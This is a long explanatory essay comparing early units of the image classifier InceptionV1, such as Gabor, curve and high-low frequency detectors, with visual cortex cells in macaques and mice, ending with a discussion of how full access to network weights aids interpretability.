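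A closer comparison also reveals differences. The average length-to-width ratio was 1.3 for Olshausen and Field's filters and about 2 for simple cells. Ringach found that sparse coding and a related theory predicted more stripes per filter than macaque cells have. Neither theory produced the blob-like fields with little orientation tuning that are common in monkey V1. Noticing that both sets of filters have stripes would not reveal these differences, and the comparison between conv2d0 and V1 mostly rests on that kind of likeness.

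### V1 cells and network units that do not fit

Many V1 cells respond to patterns more complicated than a Gabor. In *Convolutional neural network models of V1 responses to complex patterns*, Zhang, Lee and colleagues used recordings from 1,142 neurons in one macaque and 979 in another as the animals viewed thousands of black-and-white patterns, including bars, gratings, curves, corners and crosses. The researchers classed a cell as higher-order if its best response to a complex pattern was more than twice its best response to a bar or grating. A large share of the cells in V1's upper layers seemed to detect complex patterns.

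Zhang and co-authors then tried to predict each cell's responses, and small convolutional networks did better than the standard Gabor models, especially for cells that responded to complex patterns. In a separate test, later layers of a network already trained on photographs predicted V1 responses better than its earliest layers did. So some V1 cells are more like the corner and curve detectors that start to appear in InceptionV1's third layer, and V1 as a whole does not correspond to the first layer or two.

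Efficient coding can also account for some of these cells. Wu, Rockwell and colleagues used convolutional sparse coding to learn filters for corners, curves and crosses from natural scenes (*Complexity and Diversity in Sparse Code Priors Improve Receptive Field Characterization*). They put these filters in the first layer of a small network and fitted the rest of the network to the same V1 recordings. It predicted the cells' responses better than a network that started with Gabor filters, and the gain was again larger for cells that responded to complex patterns.

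InceptionV1 also has early units with no obvious counterpart in cortex. A few in conv2d0 are neither Gabors nor colour-contrast detectors. In mixed3a, some units detect the absence of colour. Almost all their large weights are negative, so any colour suppresses them. They can pick out greyscale photographs, which may be more common in some ImageNet categories than in others, but which a monkey has no obvious need to recognize. In mixed3b, some units detect fur that parts like the hair on a person's head. The Circuits group suspected that these were specific to ImageNet, which has many pictures of dogs, though a fur detector could also be useful to an animal.

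### Complex cells and the second layer

In conv2d1, the second layer, the group found units it called complex Gabors. Like complex cells, they respond to edges at a particular orientation but are less sensitive to the edge's exact position or to which side is dark. The group attributed this to the units' positive weights from several first-layer Gabors with similar orientations, and most importantly from pairs of these Gabors with opposite signs.

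To see how well this works, let p be the phase of a striped grating, and suppose that the weighted sum of one first-layer Gabor is cos p. After the ReLU, its output is max(0, cos p). Adding the output of the Gabor with opposite weights gives |cos p|, and adding a second pair a quarter-cycle away gives |cos p| + |sin p|. Neuroscientists usually describe complex cells with the energy model, which squares the weighted sums of two Gabors a quarter-cycle apart and adds the squares, giving cos² p + sin² p.

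| Response at phase p | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One unit with a ReLU | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An opposite pair | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Four units a quarter-cycle apart | 1 | 1.41 | 1 | 1.41 | 1 |
| Energy model | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An opposite pair responds equally to a grating and its contrast-reversed version, but does not respond at a phase of 90 degrees. The four-unit sum always responds, though its output varies between 1 and 1.41. Only the energy model's output is constant. InceptionV1 is closest to the four-unit sum, because its units apply a ReLU without squaring and a complex Gabor adds up several of them. The match would be exact only if the Gabors were equally strong and evenly spaced in phase, which is unlikely in such a messy layer.

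The max-pooling step between the two layers also helps, by taking each channel's largest output within every 3-by-3 block of positions. A conv2d1 unit has only one weight for each channel, so it cannot combine different positions itself. Neighbouring positions in conv2d0 are two pixels apart, which is a quarter of a cycle for a grating with an 8-pixel wavelength. After pooling across the stripes, a single Gabor would respond to this grating as strongly at a phase of 90 degrees as at 0, and would give no response only at 180. Adding the Gabor of opposite phase provides a response at 180 too, and the total then varies between one and two times the peak response of a single Gabor.

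Some of the resemblance to complex cells is therefore built in, because Google's engineers chose the pooling step, which does much the same job as the C-cells in Fukushima's neocognitron. The network had to learn the weights that combine opposite Gabors. Those weights matter most for an isolated edge, because shifting a light-to-dark edge never turns it into a dark-to-light one.

The usual laboratory test would miss some of these differences. Experimenters move a grating steadily across a cell's receptive field and divide the part of the response that rises and falls once per cycle by the average response. Ringach counted a cell as simple if this ratio was above 1 and as complex otherwise. The ratio is about 1.57 for the single unit in the table. It is 0 for the opposite pair, because the pair's response rises and falls twice per cycle. The pair would therefore count as complex, even though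 it does not respond at 90 degrees.

A complex Gabor also tolerates only small shifts, since pooling covers three positions that together span four pixels. Hubel and Wiesel's complex cells tolerated shifts across most of their receptive fields. A unit that resembles the energy model may still differ from real complex cells, because the model is an idealization. According to Zhang and co-authors, standard models explain responses to gratings better than responses to natural images, and detailed analyses of monkey V1 cells have found more components than the one or two in those models.

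### What unit 3b:379 responds to

More complicated shapes appear over the next few layers. About a quarter of the units in conv2d2 detect lines, and the layer also has detectors for corners, tiny curves and one very small circle. Triangles and larger curves appear in mixed3a. Mixed3b has detectors for spirals, S-shapes and object boundaries, and the boundary detectors use high-low frequency detectors as one of their cues. The Circuits group studied the ten curve detectors in mixed3b most closely, especially unit 379 (labelled 3b:379).

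This unit is active in about 11 percent of cases across ImageNet. Its average pre-ReLU value is about −200, so most images leave it well below the point where it would respond. Strong responses are much rarer, and their frequency falls roughly exponentially as strength increases.

Cammarata's hand-labelled images are hard to interpret. They came in equal numbers from each range of activation, so strong responses were far more common in the sample than in ImageNet. When the group corrected for this, the strong responses were too rare to show up on its plot. Most of the images labelled as curves also seemed to be ones where the unit was weakly active or silent. The group thought labelling errors partly explained this, so it did not estimate how many curves the unit misses.

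The group instead measured how much each kind of image contributes to the unit's average activation. For example, if a unit responds to 90 images with a strength of 1 and to 10 images with a strength of 30, those 10 images are a tenth of the cases but contribute 300 of the total 390, or 77 percent. By this measure, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the activation of 3b:379. The group considered this figure conservative and blamed the rest on labelling errors and noisy images. That is plausible given the faint curves it found in many unlabelled images, but the labels alone are evidence only for the 55 percent.

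Drawings give clearer evidence. Simple curves of the right orientation and radius raised the unit's response by up to 24 standard deviations above its average for ImageNet images. Changing the colour or brightness, or filling in the shape, made little difference. The unit also responded to an angle if one arm lay along its preferred curve, but it responded more strongly as the corner became rounder. It responded weakly to straight edges in a narrow range of orientations, which makes sense if an edge is a curve with a very large radius.

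The responses to the drawings were also fragile, sometimes shifting by several standard deviations after changes in orientation or curvature that a person could barely see. The group found the same fragility as early as the Gabors in conv2d1. It is hard to tell whether cortical cells share it, because the standard V4 experiments rotate each shape in steps of 45 degrees, which is far too coarse to reveal such jumps, and trial-to-trial variability in a cell's responses could hide them.

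### Curvature in V4

The best-known evidence that V4 cells respond to curvature comes from *Shape Representation in Area V4* (Pasupathy and Connor, 2001), a study of how 109 macaque neurons responded to more than 360 shapes. According to *The Roles of Endstopped and Curvature Tuned Computations in a Hierarchical Representation*, every neuron responded to a variety of very different shapes, but the shapes that excited a given neuron usually had a similar piece of boundary in the same place, such as a sharp point on the left.

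A simple formula describes this tuning. For a piece of boundary with curvature c at angle a around the shape's centre, the response is:

response = exp(−(c − μc)² / 2σc²) × exp(−(a − μa)² / 2σa²)

The μ terms give the curvature and angle that excite the neuron most, and the σ terms give its tolerance for other values. For one V4 neuron, the best fit was a curvature of 1.0 (a sharp point) with a tolerance of 0.39, and an angle of 180 degrees (on the left) with a tolerance of 23 degrees. The predicted response falls to about 15 percent of its maximum if the point moves to 135 degrees, and to 44 percent if the point stays at 180 degrees but its curvature drops to 0.5.

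The V4 formula differs somewhat from what a curve detector in InceptionV1 does. The formula includes a curve's position relative to the centre of the whole shape, while the Circuits group mostly varied the orientation and radius of isolated curves. The two descriptions are easy to confuse on a simple round shape, because the part that bulges to the left is also on the left. Distinguishing them requires shapes in which a bulge with the same orientation appears in different places, and tests that move the whole shape around the receptive field.

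Pospisil, Pasupathy and Bair (2018), in *'Artiphysiology' reveals V4-like shape tuning in a deep network*, ran tests of this kind on AlexNet, a slightly older image classifier than InceptionV1. They showed it 362 of the shapes the monkeys had seen and fitted the V4 formula to each unit's responses. The formula fitted many units about as well as it fitted good V4 neurons, although it fitted the best V4 neuron better than any unit. In a copy of AlexNet with random weights, only about 14 percent of units correlated with the formula above 0.5, so training was important for the match.

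But a good fit could be misleading. One unit in AlexNet's second layer seemed to respond to a sharp point at the upper left. When the researchers moved the shapes 13 pixels to the left, the unit's overall response was still 87 percent of its maximum, but it now responded to completely different shapes. The photographs that activated it most contained lines at a particular orientation. A sharp point at the upper left of a centred shape happened to put such a line in the right place. Only AlexNet's four deepest layers typically kept their shape tuning across positions as well as V4 neurons did.

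This result should make people cautious about calling InceptionV1's curve detectors V4-like. The drawings show that the detectors respond to curves, but not that they track where a curve lies on an object. AlexNet is a different network, so this result can't settle the question for InceptionV1's mixed3b layer, but anyone could run the same test on mixed3b. The deeper AlexNet units that passed the test were not pure shape detectors. One responded to starfish and rabbit ears, for example, and photographs excited the most V4-like units in the last layer more than eight times as strongly as the best simple shape did.

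Pospisil and colleagues also compared units and neurons directly. Of the 109 V4 neurons, 53 were closer to their best-matching AlexNet unit than to the formula, and 56 were closer to the formula. The units mostly explained the same part of the neurons' responses as the formula did. A single network unit can therefore be about as good a model of a V4 neuron as the standard formula, which leaves much of the response unexplained.

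Later experiments showed how V4 arranges its curvature cells. *Curvature-processing domains in primate V4* (Tang, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported patches about half a millimetre across that responded more to circles and curves than to triangles and straight lines. The patches covered about 12 percent of the imaged V4 surface. *Curvature domains in V4 of macaque monkey* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2020) reported small modules ordered from low to high curvature. InceptionV1's channels have no such layout, since shuffling them along with their weights would not change the network's output.

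Tang and colleagues also examined 1,923 single cells inside and outside the patches. Some responded best to whole circles, some to half-circles at one orientation, and some to both. The cells tuned to half-circles are the closest to InceptionV1's curve detectors. But neighbouring cells differed widely in their responses to other shapes, so being in a curvature patch is only a weak guide to what a cell does.

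It is also unclear where curvature tuning begins. *The Emergence of Tuning to Global Shape Properties of Radial Frequency Patterns* reports that researchers have called V4 "curvature emergent" because earlier areas do not seem to process curvature. Tang and colleagues found no curvature patches in V1 or V2. But Zhang and co-authors found some V1 cells that responded more than twice as strongly to curves as to anything else. Both findings can be true if curve-selective cells in V1 are scattered, because imaging of patches would then miss them. InceptionV1 has curve detectors of some kind in four consecutive layers, so a gradual start in cortex would match it better than a sudden one in V4.

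Visual cortex and InceptionV1 may also differ in whether they distinguish the inside of a curve from the outside. *Representation of Natural Contours by a Neural Population in Monkey V4* uses a measure of curvature that is positive where the object bulges outwards and negative where it bends inwards, so the same arc can have either sign, depending on which side belongs to the object. InceptionV1's curve detectors respond in much the same way whether or not a drawn curve is filled in, which suggests that they may largely ignore this difference. A direct test would compare their responses to the same arc with the object on one side and then on the other.

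### The comb-like lines

The curve detectors share one odd resemblance with V4. Images optimized to excite a curve detector usually contain small lines that stick out from the curve at right angles, like the teeth of a comb. The Circuits group called this combing and found it in curve detectors from many networks, including ones trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet. Another team had used a similar optimization method on a neuron in a macaque's V4, and one of the images that excited it most was a circular shape with lines sticking outwards.

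This evidence comes from a single neuron, and the Circuits group called it weak. Its value also depends on why combing occurs. One suggestion is that many curves in photographs have perpendicular lines, such as the spokes of a wheel or the marks around a clock face. Another is that the lines help to detect fur. This would be a more plausible reason for a laboratory monkey's brain to respond to them, since the monkey has presumably seen few clocks.

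A third suggestion is that combing is a side effect of how the network detects lines. Edge detectors in conv2d1 are inhibited by lines perpendicular to the ones they detect, so adding perpendicular lines may suppress edges that would otherwise interfere. If V4 shared this side effect, that would be better evidence of a similar mechanism than curve tuning is, because the task gives no reason to expect combing. Experimenters could measure how common combing is in V4 by showing neurons the same curves with and without the perpendicular lines.

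### Cells that one feature excites and another suppresses

Calling a unit or a cell a curve detector describes only what excites it. Researchers who recorded from 453 V1 neurons and 394 V4 neurons in macaques reported in 2026 that many of these cells also have a specific feature that suppresses them. Such cells fire at a moderate rate when the animal sees a plain grey screen, faster for one kind of image and slower for another.

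A recording session is too short to show a monkey a million images, so the researchers trained a "digital twin" of each neuron, a network that predicts the neuron's response to any image. They kept the 443 V1 twins and 205 V4 twins that predicted well, and used them to screen 1.2 million photographs and to optimize images for the highest and lowest predicted responses. Optimizing images this way is feature visualization applied to a model of a real neuron.

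The photographs at the bottom of a cell's response range were as similar to one another as those at the top. The suppressing feature did not seem to be simply the opposite of the exciting one, and idealized models of simple and complex cells did not reproduce the pattern. For V4 cells with this graded response, an image's similarity to the two features explained on average 23 percent of the variation in the predicted response. Replacing the two features with random images reduced this to 4 percent. The same organization appeared in mice.

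InceptionV1's curve detectors have something similar, but only before the ReLU. The images that push 3b:379 furthest below zero contain curves more than 45 degrees away from its own orientation. The ReLU then turns totals of −200 and −500 alike into 0, so 3b:379's output alone doesn't distinguish a blank wall from a strongly conflicting curve. A cell that normally fires 10 times a second can convey that difference by slowing to 2. Also, a curve at the wrong orientation is closely related to what excites the unit, while the features that suppressed V4 cells often seemed unrelated to those that excited them.

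Most of the macaque evidence comes from the digital twins, which started from networks trained to classify photographs. Some resemblance between their optimized images and a classifier's is therefore expected. For V4, the researchers checked the results with a different type of network that they trained from scratch on the recordings. They also found that the test photographs their models ranked lowest for a cell tended to lower its recorded firing. Showing animals the images optimized for suppression would be a stronger test, but this has hardly been tried.

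### Time, surroundings and other kinds of network

All these comparisons match one number from a network unit with a cell's average response. But a cell's response develops over time. In some of the simple cells that Ringach recorded, usually ones sensitive to the direction of movement, the receptive field's phase shifted during the response. Signals from later areas and neighbouring cells can also alter a response while it is under way, which cannot happen in InceptionV1 because its signals only run forwards.

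A cell's surroundings matter too. Mély and Serre describe divisive normalization, in which the activity of other cells divides a cell's response:

response = own drive / (k + combined activity of other cells)

If k is 1, a drive of 4 with a combined activity of 3 gives a response of 4 / (1 + 3), or 1. Doubling the contrast might double both, giving 8 / (1 + 6), or about 1.14, so the response levels off. The other cells can include ones with the same tuning whose receptive fields lie outside the cell's own, so a pattern there can weaken the cell's response even though it would not excite the cell by itself. InceptionV1's early layers have a simpler version, which divides by the activity of other channels at the same position and leaves out the surroundings.

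Cortex also has many types of inhibitory cell, and recent wiring maps in mice and flies show that particular types target particular groups of excitatory cells. In InceptionV1, the same unit can excite one later unit and inhibit another. A circuit in cortex and one in InceptionV1 could therefore have the same tuning but very different parts.

Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026), in *IRIS*, found orientation tuning in vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer onwards. They tested the models with gratings at 36 orientations, four phases and five stripe widths. The tuned features typically had tuning widths of 15 to 40 degrees, similar to V1 cells. So orientation tuning does not require a convolutional network, although each patch is still a small local window on the image.

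The training objective had the largest effect on where this tuning appeared. In most of the models, it was strongest in the early or middle layers and then declined, but in a model trained to fill in missing parts of images, one measure of it kept rising up to the last layer. Natural images may explain why networks develop oriented features at all, but the training objective affects how deep in the network they persist.

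Mohan and colleagues used the energy model to combine each feature's responses to the four phases before measuring its tuning, so their results do not show whether the features themselves behave like simple or complex cells. They also used only gratings, which would not reveal a feature that responds mainly to corners or curves, as many V1 cells do.

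## The high-low frequency prediction and its test in mice

Neuroscientists knew of cells tuned to edges and curves long before the Circuits group found such detectors in InceptionV1, so neither feature was a real prediction about brains. Olah and colleagues thought that a feature found first in a network and then in brains would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Their candidate was the high-low frequency detector, which neuroscientists had suggested. In 2026, mouse vision researchers reported V1 cells that resemble these detectors.

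*Zoom In* also contains a standard for judging such a match, though it applies the standard only to artificial networks. Two features can respond to many of the same images and still differ in important ways, as a fur detector and a dog-body detector would. Researchers therefore need to show that both systems have formed the same feature, not just correlated ones. To claim that the circuits also match, they need to show that similar connections build the feature in both.

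### The detectors in InceptionV1

Spatial frequency is how often a pattern repeats over a given distance, so woven cloth has a high frequency and a soft shadow has a low one. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (Schubert, Voss et al., 2021) described fifteen of the 256 units in layer mixed3a that respond to a high frequency on one side of the receptive field and a low frequency on the other. Each unit responds most strongly to a limited range of orientations, and together they cover all 360 degrees.

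The photographs that excite these units often show a sharp object against a blurred background, such as the feathers on a hummingbird's head. But the units also respond to brushed metal beside a shiny screen and to the text of a watermark. Schubert and colleagues distinguish them from boundary detectors because a change of frequency is enough to excite them, even without an object boundary.

The weights show how the units work. In the layer before, one group of units responds to fine patterns and another to coarse ones, mostly regardless of orientation. If H and L stand for the activity of these two groups, a detector for fine texture on the left does roughly this:

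response = max(0, H_left − H_right + L_right − L_left)

With fine texture on the left and coarse on the right, H_left and L_right are both 1 and the response is 2. If fine texture covers the whole field, the two H terms cancel and the response is 0. Coarse texture on the left and fine on the right gives −2, which the ReLU turns into 0.

Units in the next layer use the detectors mainly to find object boundaries, and often respond regardless of which side is fine and which is coarse. Schubert and colleagues found similar families in AlexNet, InceptionV4 and a residual network, always between 29 and 33 percent of the way through the layers. They also found some candidates in an AlexNet trained on photographs of places. The feature therefore seems common among image classifiers, although all of these networks learned from photographs.

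### The inception loop

Ding, Tran and colleagues published the mouse study, *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, in *Nature Neuroscience* in 2026. They had posted a preprint, *Bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*, in 2023 and a revised version in April 2025.

They used an inception loop, a method that searches for good stimuli mostly in a model, as was done with the digital twins of macaque neurons. On the first day, they showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs from ImageNet for half a second each. They recorded thousands of V1 cells at once using two-photon calcium imaging, which tracks a protein that glows more brightly when a cell is active. Overnight, they trained small convolutional networks to predict each cell's response to any image, correcting for eye movements, pupil size and running.

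The researchers tested the predictions on 100 photographs held back from training, each shown to the mice ten times. They divided each neuron's correlation between predicted and recorded responses by the highest value the neuron's own variability would allow. The median of these normalized correlations was 0.71 across 33,714 neurons from 14 mice.

Next, they optimized an image to excite each model neuron as strongly as possible. Starting from noisy copies of this best image, they made 20 new images that were as different from one another as possible but still evoked at least 85 percent of the best response in the model. The quantity they minimized was:

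loss = average of max(0.85 − response / best response, 0) − λ × distance between the two most similar images

An image that evokes 80 percent of the best response adds 0.05 to the total being averaged, while one that evokes 90 percent adds nothing. The second term pushes the two most similar images apart, which keeps the set from collapsing into a few clusters. The number λ sets the weight given to variety. Schubert and colleagues had used a similar method on one of the high-low frequency detectors, and every image still showed the contrast in frequency.

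On the second day, Ding and colleagues showed the images to the same neurons. In 500 neurons from eight mice, the varied images evoked on average 75 percent of the response to the best image, compared with 85 percent in the model. As a control, they also showed versions of the best image changed in random directions, all closer to it than any of the varied images were. These control images evoked 55 percent as much activity as the varied ones. The cells therefore tolerated the changes found with the model better than smaller random changes.

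### Cells with a two-part receptive field

For some cells, the 20 images were nearly identical, as expected for a classical simple cell. For a few, the images were stripes that differed only in phase, as expected for a complex cell. But many cells fitted neither type. One part of the image stayed the same in all 20 versions, while the other part showed different pieces of a single texture. Ding and colleagues call these cells bipartite.

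To test this description, they built new images by combining the fixed part of a cell's best image with random pieces of a texture optimized for the variable part. In mice, these images evoked 86 percent as much activity as the original varied images, while images that filled the whole receptive field with texture evoked only 31 percent. Blanking out the fixed part of the best image lowered the response to 74 percent, and blanking out the variable part lowered it to 33 percent.

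Bipartite cells may not be a distinct class. Ding and colleagues scored each cell on how much of its receptive field could hold a shifting texture without weakening the response. The median was 0.53 for simulated simple cells, 0.65 for mouse cells and 0.87 for simulated complex cells. But the mouse cells are not just a blend of simple and complex cells. When the researchers laid the fixed pattern and the texture on top of each other instead of side by side, the images were less varied and excited the model neurons less.

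### Frequency and object boundaries

The resemblance to high-low frequency detectors depends on the two parts preferring different frequencies. Ding and colleagues compared the parts' preferred frequencies in the models of 1,200 randomly chosen neurons. The variable part preferred the higher frequency in about 77 percent of them, and the fixed part did in about 5 percent.

They also pasted patches of natural photographs into one part at a time. The predicted response tended to rise with the frequency in the variable part and fall with the frequency in the fixed part. But the median correlations were only 0.09 and −0.14, so frequency alone accounted for about 1 or 2 percent of the variation in a typical neuron's predicted response. The patches also differed in many other ways, which would have hidden some of the effect.

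To see whether the cells might help separate objects from backgrounds, the researchers searched more than a million crops from photographs in which people had outlined the birds by hand. For each neuron, they took the 100 crops with the highest predicted responses. In 51 percent of neurons, these crops matched the cell's layout (bird on the variable part, background on the fixed part) better than random crops did, and in 5 percent they matched it worse. This doesn't necessarily mean that the cells favour objects, because bird photographers often keep the bird sharp and the background blurred.

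To address this problem, Ding and colleagues made a second set of images. They kept each bird's outline but filled the bird and the background with striped gratings, choosing the frequency of each independently. The variable part now tended to line up with the finer stripes, whether they were in the bird or the background. High-low frequency detectors behave similarly, because they respond to a change in frequency whether or not it marks the edge of an object.

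These images formed four equally large groups. Each image in one group had a uniform grating, and those in the other groups had boundaries where the frequency, the orientation or both changed. For 99 percent of neurons, the most exciting image came from a group with boundaries, compared with 75 percent expected by chance. Most simulated simple and complex cells preferred a uniform grating.

The preference for frequency was weaker. Among neurons that preferred a boundary, 78 percent favoured a group in which the frequency changed and 60 percent a group in which the orientation changed. Picking at random among the three groups with boundaries would give 67 percent for each. Many of these cells may therefore detect differences in texture generally, with frequency the most important but not the only one.

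### What the wiring adds

Ding and colleagues also used MICrONS, a connectome of part of a mouse's visual cortex with recordings from the same cells. They asked whether cells send signals to cells that tolerate more variation in the image than they do, as Hubel and Wiesel had proposed for simple and complex cells. They measured tolerance with an index based on how much a cell's 20 images differed, from 0 for an ideal simple cell to 1 for an ideal complex cell.

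They had suitable data on the outgoing connections of 19 neurons, which formed 706 connected pairs. They compared these with 18,162 pairs whose fibres passed within 0.005 millimetres of each other without connecting. On average, the second cell's index was higher than the first cell's by 0.16 in connected pairs and by 0.14 in unconnected ones. The difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04), whereas the 2025 preprint had reported p < 0.0001 for the same two averages. Cells with low tolerance also made more connections for the length of fibre they had available.

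These results modestly support a hierarchy within V1, but they do not show how the cortex builds a bipartite cell. The analysis did not test whether cells that prefer fine textures connect to one part of the field and cells that prefer coarse patterns connect to the other. That wiring would be the counterpart of the circuit in InceptionV1. Ding and colleagues expect more complete wiring maps to allow finer tests of how a bipartite cell's inputs jointly shape its properties.

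### How close is the match?

| | High-low frequency detectors | Bipartite cells |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Fourth layer of InceptionV1 | Upper layers of mouse V1 |
| How common | 15 of 256 units | About 77 percent of sampled neurons have the frequency difference |
| High-frequency part | Responds to fine patterns in general | Responds to one kind of texture in any position |
| Low-frequency part | Responds to coarse patterns in general | Responds to a particular pattern in a fixed position |
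| Orientations | A family covers the full circle | No family described |
| Known inputs | Units for fine and coarse patterns, with opposite effects on the two sides | Unknown |
| Role | Mainly helps later units detect boundaries | Perhaps helps to separate objects from backgrounds |

The high-frequency parts match fairly well. When Ding and colleagues replaced a cell's preferred texture with textures optimized for other neurons, the response fell only to 74 percent. Many different textures can therefore drive this part of the cell's receptive field, though less strongly than the preferred one.

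The low-frequency parts match less well. A high-low frequency detector should respond to almost any coarse pattern on its low-frequency side, whereas a bipartite cell responds best to a specific arrangement there. Replacing the fixed part with random pieces of photographs lowered the response to 55 percent. This was not a fully fair comparison, because some of the pieces would have contained fine detail, which would also weaken a high-low frequency detector's response. Using only smooth or coarse pieces would show whether the cell's response depends on the particular pattern or just on low frequency.

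Only about 6 percent of the units in mixed3a are high-low frequency detectors, while most of the sampled mouse neurons showed the frequency difference to some degree. In mice, the difference could therefore be a general tendency of V1 rather than a sign of a specialized cell type. By the standard in *Zoom In*, the model and mouse features are clearly related, but nobody has shown that they are the same.

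### Prediction and discovery

The mouse researchers do not seem to have set out to test the prediction. They first publicly reported their finding in a March 2022 conference abstract by Ding and eight co-authors, *Inception loops reveal novel spatially-localized phase invariance in mouse primary visual cortex*. They described cells that tolerate phase shifts within one region of the receptive field, and mentioned neither a contrast in frequency nor similar units in artificial networks. The 2023 preprint introduced the term "bipartite" and reported that the division between the two parts of the receptive field lined up with boundaries where the frequency changed.

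By April 2025, Ding and colleagues had also noted in the abstract that similar patterns strongly activate some artificial units, and suggested that "universal visual representations" govern both kinds of system. They left this out of the published abstract. In the discussion section, they still write that the cells' two-part structure "closely parallels" high-low frequency detectors, and they cite Schubert and colleagues' article from the Circuits thread. They conclude more cautiously that the combination may be a common feature of biological and artificial vision, and they describe the study as exploratory.

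Sophia Sanborn is a link between the two projects. Olah and colleagues thanked her for discussing connections with neuroscience, and she is an author of the 2025 and 2026 versions, though not of the 2023 one. This does not show who noticed the parallel.

In one respect, an accidental match is better evidence than a deliberate test, because researchers looking for high-low frequency detectors might have chosen stimuli and analyses that made the cells look more like such detectors. Ding and colleagues used the model to find the images, and they found the two-part structure in the results before they published any comparison with networks.

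Matches are easier to find after the fact, because the Circuits group described hundreds of early units and a mouse cell with an unusual property might well resemble one of them. Olah and colleagues reduced this problem by naming a candidate in advance, but they did not specify an animal, a brain area or how close the match had to be. The result is weaker than the "extremely strong evidence" they had in mind, but it is still the best example so far of a feature that researchers described in networks before anyone reported something like it in an animal.

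### Could the model have produced the pattern?

Convolutional networks trained on photographs tend to develop high-low frequency detectors. Ding and colleagues used convolutional networks and ImageNet photographs to study their mice, so the frequency contrast might come from the model rather than the mice. One reason to doubt this is that they trained the models to predict mouse responses, not to classify objects, so the models' features did not come from a classifier.

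The researchers also put 60 simulated simple cells and 60 simulated complex cells through the same procedure, including added noise and a newly trained network. The method correctly recovered both classical types, with only tiny frequency differences between the parts of their fields. So a convolutional network does not add a strong frequency contrast to every cell it models. A stricter control would simulate cells with two-part fields but no frequency preference, and check that the model does not give them one.

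The recording method could also be a source of error, because calcium imaging can mix the signals of neighbouring cells, and a texture cell mixed with a simple cell might look bipartite. Ding and colleagues repeated the analysis with electrodes and found similar scores for single cells. The 2025 preprint adds that electrode signals combining several cells scored higher, so mixing can inflate the measure, but it does not seem to explain the main result. The electrode check was not fully independent, because in one version the researchers reused part of a network they had trained on the imaging data.

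In the University of Göttingen's press release *How mice see* (2026), co-author Alexander Ecker says that the predicted images "are not fantasies of our AI model". The recordings from the second day are the strongest evidence for this, because the images strongly excited real cells. The evidence also supports the two-part structure, since the researchers blanked out and swapped the parts in live animals.

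The evidence is more limited for frequency. The bird photographs, gratings and pasted patches were all used to test the model. The animals saw images that contained a frequency contrast, but the researchers did not vary that contrast on its own to see how the cells' firing changed.

Schubert and colleagues tested high-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 with drawings that had a fine pattern on one side and a coarse pattern on the other, varying the orientation and the ratio between the two frequencies. Neuroscientists could show mice the same drawings on the second day of an inception loop and record from bipartite cells. If the cells are like high-low frequency detectors, they should respond strongly when the finer pattern covers the variable part of their receptive field, and much less when the two patterns switch sides or have the same frequency.

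### From mice to primates

Most comparisons between InceptionV1 and the brain involve macaques, whose V1 differs from that of mice. In *Heterogeneous orientation tuning in the primary visual cortex of mice*, Fu, Pierzchlewicz and colleagues contrast the complex images that best excite mouse V1 cells with the Gabor-like receptive fields of primates. They found that a mouse cell's orientation tuning can vary from one part of its receptive field to another. Two-part fields may therefore be more typical of mouse V1 than of primate V1. However, many cells in the upper layers of macaque V1 also respond best to patterns more complex than a Gabor.

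People use spatial frequency to tell objects from backgrounds, and often see the region with finer detail as the object. Ding and colleagues mention this as a reason to look for high-low frequency detectors in primates, but it doesn't show whether single cells detect the cue or where those cells would be. In a primate, they might be in V2 or V4 rather than V1, which would fit InceptionV1, where the detectors come three layers after the first Gabor filters.

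Finding such cells in macaques would greatly strengthen the case for universality, because two quite different mammals and several artificial networks would share the feature. If macaques lack them, the resemblance between InceptionV1 and the mouse would still need explaining, but it would be harder to argue that learning from natural images leads every capable visual system to this feature. Ding and colleagues call the comparison with nonhuman primates important and leave it to future work.

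## What full access to the weights adds

The mouse study could show what bipartite cells respond to, but not which inputs cause those responses. Schubert and colleagues answered that question for high-low frequency detectors by looking at the weights. In March 2021, Olah argued in *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* that this kind of access makes networks far easier to study than brains. He listed six advantages and urged researchers to exploit them "as ruthlessly as possible", because neuroscientists have worked for decades without them and have only started to understand the brain.

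### Six advantages over neuroscience

The most obvious difference is in recording. Researchers can measure how every unit in a network responds to millions of images, and a unit gives exactly the same response to an image each time, even a year later. Neuroscientists can now record from thousands of cells at once in a mouse, but a cell's response varies from one showing of an image to the next. If this variation is random, halving the error in the average response takes four times as many showings.

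Olah argued that even a complete connectome would not give the sign or strength of each connection. This is less true of flies than it was in 2021. The FlyWire project mapped 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses in the brain of an adult female fruit fly, and researchers have assigned a main neurotransmitter to most of the neurons. The neurotransmitter is a clue to whether a cell excites or inhibits its targets, and the number of synapses between two cells is a rough guide to the strength of their connection. Neither is a measured weight, and the same neurotransmitter can excite one cell and inhibit another, depending on their receptors.

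Olah contrasted the thousand or so units in InceptionV1's early layers with the 150 million neurons of human V1. Weight sharing accounts for only part of that gap. Counting every copy of every unit, InceptionV1's first five layers hold about 2.2 million units, about 70 times fewer than V1 has neurons. Weight sharing then reduces the number of different units to study by a further factor of about 2,000. (The essay gives a factor of 10,000 or more for networks of this type, but in InceptionV1 that fits only the first layer.) Neuroscientists can sort cells into types, and they have a comprehensive catalogue of types for the fly's visual system, but two cells of the same type each have their own synapses, which can differ.

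In the essay, Olah also discusses optimized images. He found it very hard to tell whether a unit detects a dog's head, part of the head, or something that merely tends to appear alongside dogs. This was harder still because nobody has a list of everything a unit might do, so researchers can't simply design an experiment to choose among the possibilities. Optimization doesn't need such a list. For a real cell, however, neuroscientists have to optimize the image on a model of the cell, and Olah worried that the image might contain things that excite the model but not the cell. The researchers in the mouse study partly addressed this worry by showing their images to live animals and then blanking out or swapping parts of the images. This works, but each new question requires more recording time. With a network, the remaining doubts are about how well the optimized image represents the unit.

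Researchers can also change any unit or single weight in a network, then undo the change. Neuroscientists can use light to silence or activate chosen cells temporarily, a method called optogenetics, but they have no comparable way to set one synapse in a living brain to a chosen strength. The essay cites two experiments that switched off parts of networks. One removed trees and windows from the pictures an image generator produced, and the other blinded a game-playing agent to a particular enemy while leaving its other skills intact.

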